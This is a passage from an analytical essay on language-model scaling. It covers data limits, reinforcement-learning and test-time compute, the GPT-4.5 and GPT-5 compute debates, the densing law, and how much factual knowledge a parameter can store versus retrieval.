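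Sparse models may make the data shortage worse. A contributor to the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests that a model using one parameter in 32 might do best with 240 tokens per active parameter, six times the figure the same writer assumes for a dense model. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum post, estimates that a leading 2026 model has enough data, but that a 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much as is available. It assumes the 2028 model is 24 times larger but has only 15 times the compute. These are informed guesses by individuals, and nobody has tested the ratios at that scale.

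Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learned almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as from new text, but that further passes soon added little. The figure of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by four would count repetition twice. Sparse models also overfit more on repeated text. Moonshot reworded Wikipedia text for Kimi K2, which worked better than plain repetition, but rewording adds no new facts.

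Synthetic data can add something new if the developer can check it, for example by verifying a mathematical answer or running a program. But making up for a shortage of data this way takes more compute. Training on a token takes six operations per active parameter, and writing the token takes another two if the model that writes the data is the same size as the one that learns from it. Synthetic text therefore takes a third more compute than ordinary text. If the developer throws away nine out of ten attempts, each useful token takes 26 operations per active parameter, more than four times as many as a token of ordinary text.

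### Compute that the 6ND rule leaves out

The 6ND rule covers pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have also spent much more on reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing each token and training on it again takes about eight operations per active parameter:

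reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 8 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens in all the answers, assuming that the developer trains on every one. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 attempts 100,000 problems 100 times each and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 100 billion tokens and 3 × 10²² FLOP, or just under 1% of what the model's pretraining took. The real cost is higher than this suggests, because chips work inefficiently when they write one token at a time.

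Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. It cites an estimate that reinforcement-learning compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep up this pace for more than one or two years because they would reach the limits of their computing clusters.

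Reinforcement learning trained models to reason at length before they answer, which takes test-time compute. The smaller gpt-oss model, with 3.6 billion active parameters, writes around 20,000 tokens per competition problem at its highest setting. GPT-3 would use as much arithmetic to write about 410 tokens. A small model that reasons at length can thus use as much computation on a question as a far larger one that answers at once. However, on many reasoning tests, raising the share of correct answers from 20% to 80% takes roughly 100 times as much computation per answer, and the developer has to supply that computation again for every question.

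Epoch AI found that ECI scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models that set a new record on the index, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Scores rose by 6 points a year among other record-setting models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The first trend is based on 13 models and the second on 10.

The difference is large, but it doesn't show what reasoning alone contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the report behind the finding, notes that developers increased test-time compute, expanded reinforcement learning and introduced long written reasoning within the same few months. Three of its four measures of progress sped up at about that time. All three are weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth gives models only five attempts to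 submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the other measures sped up.

The timing isn't certain either. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Something else may have helped start it, or the data may be too noisy to date the change that precisely.

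### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, but the model disappointed many people. Epoch AI gives it 137.6 points on the ECI, five fewer than OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had come out two months earlier. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an existing, smaller Claude Sonnet model and saw this as a disaster.

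GPT-4.5 did as well as expected for its compute, or slightly better, when tmychow compared it with Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024. A line through those models' scores predicts how much scores should rise with compute. The models range from 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so differences in training method should matter little. In Epoch's data, GPT-4.5 beat every earlier model without reasoning training and scored two points above the trend for such models.

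GPT-4.5's reception therefore shows that a large pretraining run had come to offer less improvement for its cost than reasoning training. It doesn't show that larger models had stopped improving. The usual comparison with o1 is also unfair, because o1 had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 didn't. A better test would give the same reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and to a smaller one. Outsiders also can't separate the effect of GPT-4.5's size from that of its data, because OpenAI disclosed neither.

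GPT-4.5 compares less favorably with Kimi K2, which came out less than five months later. K2 doesn't reason at length before answering, yet it scored 140.6. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as much compute. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so K2 may not be better. Even a tie would mean that better methods had made up for a hundredfold difference in compute, at least on these benchmarks.

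GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the compute of the previous whole-numbered version, and the same increase would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI argues that it probably used less than even GPT-4.5, because post-training had become a much better use of compute and OpenAI couldn't yet apply it at GPT-4.5's scale. Reinforcement learning on a bigger model takes longer to run and needs more experiments and more good practice problems. With Anthropic ahead in coding, OpenAI had little time, so it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. Saving on running costs may have been another reason, but Epoch doubts this mattered much, because OpenAI could also have distilled a large model into a small one.

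Outsiders inferred this, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The inference covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because once post-training takes up a large share of the budget, expanding it further takes as much compute as expanding pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but has not given a compute figure, so the forecast remains unconfirmed.

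### Which factor is the binding limit?

A binding limit is the factor whose increase would help most per dollar. Developers can choose any number of parameters, but more parameters require more compute and memory. Public text is cheap to copy, so until it runs out, training on more tokens also mainly requires more compute.

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough comparison of the effects of adding parameters and adding training tokens in dense models. Doubling either one doubles the training compute, so the better choice is the one that reduces prediction error more.

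| Model | Drop in error from twice the parameters | Drop in error from twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017 | 0.007 |

More training tokens would have helped GPT-3 more than twice as much as more parameters. For Llama 3 70B, more parameters would have helped more than more tokens. By this measure, the tighter limit had shifted from data to parameters by 2024, but only if training is the only cost counted. A model with twice the parameters also costs twice as much to run. If the model serves 66 trillion tokens, the volume at which 70 billion parameters is the best size, adding parameters and adding training tokens are equally good per dollar.

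In late 2024, spending on reinforcement learning was better value than spending on a larger model or more text. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. It estimates that tripling post-training, for an extra $4 million, helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, for an extra $400 million. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match the original model. Epoch warns that its estimates of these savings are rough, come from limited data and vary with the benchmark. Reinforcement learning was still the better value even if the estimates are several times too high.

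This advantage disappears after a little more than four triplings, when post-training in this example uses as much compute as pretraining. Good practice problems may also run short, which would be a new kind of data limit.

Compute has most likely been the main limit on progress since 2021. Developers need it to train larger models, generate data once text is scarce, expand reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and test new methods. A shortage of public text could become a tighter limit on pretraining before the end of the decade, but only to the extent that synthetic data can't replace the missing text.

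The supply of compute is also growing more slowly than the compute used in training, partly because training runs are getting longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than nine months make little economic sense. At that rate, developers would reach nine months around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

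The other reason is the supply of chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. For now, the leading companies can outpace that by buying a larger share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects this to work for only a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. AI companies' capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a much faster build-out would be hard to pay for. If training compute slowed to 2.5-fold growth a year, a developer following the Chinchilla law would enlarge its models 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold at today's pace.

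## What do more parameters still buy?

Developers with more compute still have to decide how much of it to use for model size, and recent small models are an argument for using little. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), citing Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that in 2022 the smallest model that scored above 60% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could do it. The price of that performance fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

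The figure of 540 billion seems too high as a starting point, because DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022 with only 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the size needed fell 18-fold in about two years instead of 142-fold, which is still fast, since it means halving about every six months. Notable models were still getting bigger on average, according to the same article. The small models had caught up with the large models of two years earlier, which is easier than matching the large models of their own time.

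### How the densing law measures density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned this kind of comparison into a trend. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. Its density is the ratio of that count to its actual parameter count. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

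The researchers couldn't train a reference model of every size, so they estimated effective sizes from six small ones. These had from 5 million to 828 million parameters and trained on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. Xiao and colleagues measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to test questions, including reasoning steps written by GPT-4o, and fitted a scaling law to the error:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

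Models this small mostly guess at random on the tests themselves, so the researchers linked the error to test scores by fitting an S-shaped curve to larger, well-trained models. To find a model's effective size, they use the curve to convert its score into an error, then use the scaling law to find the N that would reach that error with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open-weight base models, which are models that have not yet had post-training, using five tests of exam knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Two of the densest models, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3. A line through the record-holders gives

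ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × days + constant

so density doubles every ln(2)/0.0073 = 95 days. The published version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grows about 11-fold a year.

Shrinking an existing model usually did not make it denser. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger ones they were made from, either by distillation or by removing the least important parts. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original, perhaps because the others had too little training after they were shrunk.

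### Could leaked tests or narrow benchmarks explain it?

Part of the growth in density comes from overtraining. The density calculation assumes reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens, but real models now train on far more. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens matches one with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Longer training alone would give the smaller model a density of 2.9, about as high as the best that Xiao and colleagues measured. This is only a rough comparison, because the formula describes error on ordinary text. But Sturb and LawrenceC, who checked Bojie Li's study of obscure facts, also ask whether the law just reflects growing compute spent on small models.

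Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth largely to more and better training data. The first Llama model scored only as well as a reference model less than a tenth of its size, even though it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than the reference models did. The amount of data therefore can't explain its low score. The reference models trained on the newer text collection behind MiniCPM-3, which may simply be better or may resemble the tests more closely.

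Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text, could greatly raise the measured density. If a model with ten times the parameters scores 15 points higher, then 4.5 extra points from contamination would double a model's effective size. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models to limit such problems, but they concede that some models are "overoptimized towards benchmarks". Their trend line follows only the record-holders, whose scores are the most likely to be inflated. One record-holder, MiniCPM-3-4B, comes from their own team.

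However, a single leak would raise density only once. To produce the whole trend in this example, contamination would have to add another 15 points every year. Contamination should also raise scores on all kinds of public tests. Bojie Li collected developers' published scores for open-weight models and estimated how much scores rose each month for models of the same size.

| Test | Content | Models | Points gained a month at a given size |
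|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of a given size hardly improved on SimpleQA, even though its short answers should be easy to memorise. This is some evidence that contamination is not the main cause of the gains on the other tests. But ten models is a small sample, and developers may have tried harder to raise their scores on those tests. Some of the gain on GPQA probably comes from newer models reasoning at length, which raises the score at a given size but takes more computation per answer.

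The narrow choice of tests is a bigger problem for the densing law than contamination. A law based on GPQA would show much faster growth than one based on MMLU, and one based on SimpleQA would show almost none. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks. Their five tests are good evidence that small models have improved at exams, mathematics and programming, but none of the five measures recall of obscure facts.

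### How many bits can a parameter hold?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how much room facts such as birthdays take up in a model. They invented up to 20 million people and chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random. The employer determined the city where the person worked. A program then turned these details into short biographies, choosing from 50 sentence templates for each detail.

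Because the details are random, the amount of information can be calculated exactly. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so choosing one takes log₂(67,200) = 16.0 bits. The birth city takes 7.6 bits, the university 8.2, the field 6.6, the employer 8.0 and the pronoun 1, for a total of 47.6 bits. With a million people, each name adds about 7 more bits, so the full set of biographies holds about 55 million bits.

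Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on such biographies and measured how accurately each model had learned them. They used the accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits the model must have stored. With enough training, this minimum was about 2 bits per parameter whatever the model's depth and width, so about 27 million parameters would be enough for the million people.

A model had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, it stored 1 bit per parameter. At the same 100 exposures, capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold when seven eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to twofold.

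Lower precision can also reduce how many facts a model stores. Rounding the finished model's parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce its capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A gigabyte of memory therefore holds about 40% more facts at 8 bits per parameter than at 4. Models such as Kimi K3, which stores its parameters at 4 bits, may have lost some knowledge this way, though developers could probably avoid part of the loss by planning for low precision during training.

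Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took that level as the model's capacity. Models trained on real text also memorised until they reached capacity, then began to generalise and retained less about particular training texts.

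*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of test in 96 runs, training models to learn random labels, and reports a capacity of only 0.78 bits per parameter. The three results differ by a factor of almost five, so capacity per parameter is not a universal constant. But in all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Whether large models need all this capacity is less clear. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters. But Bojie Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes over the data.

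Most obscure facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times on the web, so a model may fail to learn them even if it has the capacity to store them. Larger models learn more from each token, which could explain why they recall more rare facts. If so, better training text could partly replace extra parameters, as Moonshot's reworded Wikipedia text did for Kimi K2.

### Recall at a given size

If knowledge takes a fixed number of bits per fact, new models shouldn't know many more facts than old models of the same size. Bojie Li tested this with 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Using the same obscure questions as in his estimates of closed models' sizes, he fitted

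accuracy = c + s × log₁₀(N) + t × months

where N is the total parameter count, s is the gain from a tenfold increase in size and t is the monthly gain at a given size. Without the time term, s is 0.149. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a given size should therefore rise by 0.149 × 0.301/3.5, or about 0.0129 a month, which is 15 percentage points a year.

The measured rise was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. The densing law predicts that the newest models in the study recall as much as September 2023 models about 600 times their size. At the measured rate, they recall as much as September 2023 models about twice their size. The interval includes zero improvement, and at its upper end, density for facts would double every 14 months. The result therefore rules out the densing law's rate but not a slow improvement.

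This is one of the most reliable results in Li's study. Sturb and LawrenceC, who rejected his first size estimates, tried hard to overturn it. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and left out the reasoning versions and the open-weight models that Li had used to sort the questions. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero. The result also holds with and without a penalty for wrong answers, so a change in how often models refuse is unlikely to explain it.

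Li says he has falsified the densing law. Sturb and LawrenceC think this claim goes too far, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover obscure facts. Li's finding and the law can both be true, since a small model from 2026 may solve problems that much larger models from 2023 could not, yet recall no more facts than a 2023 model of its own size.

Storage capacity grows in proportion to size, but Li's scores rise by only about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, because a few facts appear very often on the web and a vast number appear rarely. Models learn the common facts first, and the rarer the facts, the more of them there are to learn. A tenfold increase in size raised scores by only 7 points on the easiest questions, which almost every model could answer. It raised them by 30 points in the fourth of the seven tiers and by 2 points in the seventh, where even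 large models could answer few questions.

### Total and active parameters

Factual recall seems to depend on all the parameters a sparse model stores, including those it doesn't use for most tokens. Li's R² is 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones. This gap overstates the difference, but Sturb and LawrenceC report that other comparisons support the conclusion. A sparse model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active recalls about as much as a dense model with 600 billion, and far more than a dense model with 37 billion.

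Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is better evidence because they controlled the training data. Their sparse models had 32 experts and used 8.8% of the parameters for each token. Even so, the models' capacity to store facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of dense models with the same total number of parameters.

Google's results for Switch and Apple's reading tests of sparse models suggest that reasoning depends more on active parameters. In Li's comparison of published scores, total size accounts for 90% of the variation on SimpleQA but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. The lower figure doesn't show that active parameters would predict GPQA scores better, because Li didn't test that and newer models' better training accounts for some of the variation.

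Step-by-step reasoning partly compensated for a low active parameter count in Apple's tests, but it helps much less when a model lacks knowledge. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning raised factual recall by only 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact that it stored weakly, but it can't supply one that the model never stored. OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions, which use more computation for each answer, scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions in three of four cases.

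These results fit the design of the newest trillion-parameter models, which can store facts in their many experts and use long reasoning to compensate for activating relatively few parameters per token.

### Can a model look facts up instead?

If extra parameters mainly store facts, a search engine may be a cheaper substitute. Omdia's analyst gives this as one reason why models are growing more slowly. Retrieval helps with rare facts, and Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and others in which it succeeded where the models' own memory failed. A search can also return newer information than the model learned in training. For example, a model trained on old text might give Los Gatos as the headquarters of the electronics company Roku, which moved to San Jose in 2019.

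But Wikidata had the wrong city too. When Li checked small samples of the database's more obscure entries against the web, about 95% of the founding years were right, but only a quarter of the headquarters were. A model that copies whatever it finds will repeat such errors. Searches can also be ambiguous. One of Li's questions asked which country Cape Simpson is in, but Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica each have one. A model needs some knowledge of the subject already to choose between conflicting sources or places with the same name.

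A model also needs to notice when it should search, and some models are bad at this. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer one of Li's harder questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time rather than admitting that it didn't know. The small versions of GPT-5 gave wrong answers in only 3% to 4% of such cases and otherwise declined to answer. Developers can therefore train even small models to be cautious, although a cautious model may also decline to answer questions it could have got right.

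Missing facts are harder to make up for when nothing in the task prompts the model to search for them. For example, a programming assistant whose training data didn't cover a software library may write hundreds of lines of code that the library already provides. Neither the bits-per-parameter experiments nor Li's questions measure how often this happens in real work. Researchers could find out by giving the same tasks to a small model with a search tool and an equally well-trained, much larger model without one.

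Each lookup also takes computation. If a model reads 5,000 tokens of search results for a question that would otherwise take 100 tokens, it does about 50 times as much arithmetic. A stored fact takes up memory all the time, but all users share that memory. Storage therefore makes most sense for knowledge that many people need often, while search is usually better for rarely needed facts, such as the founding year of a village museum.
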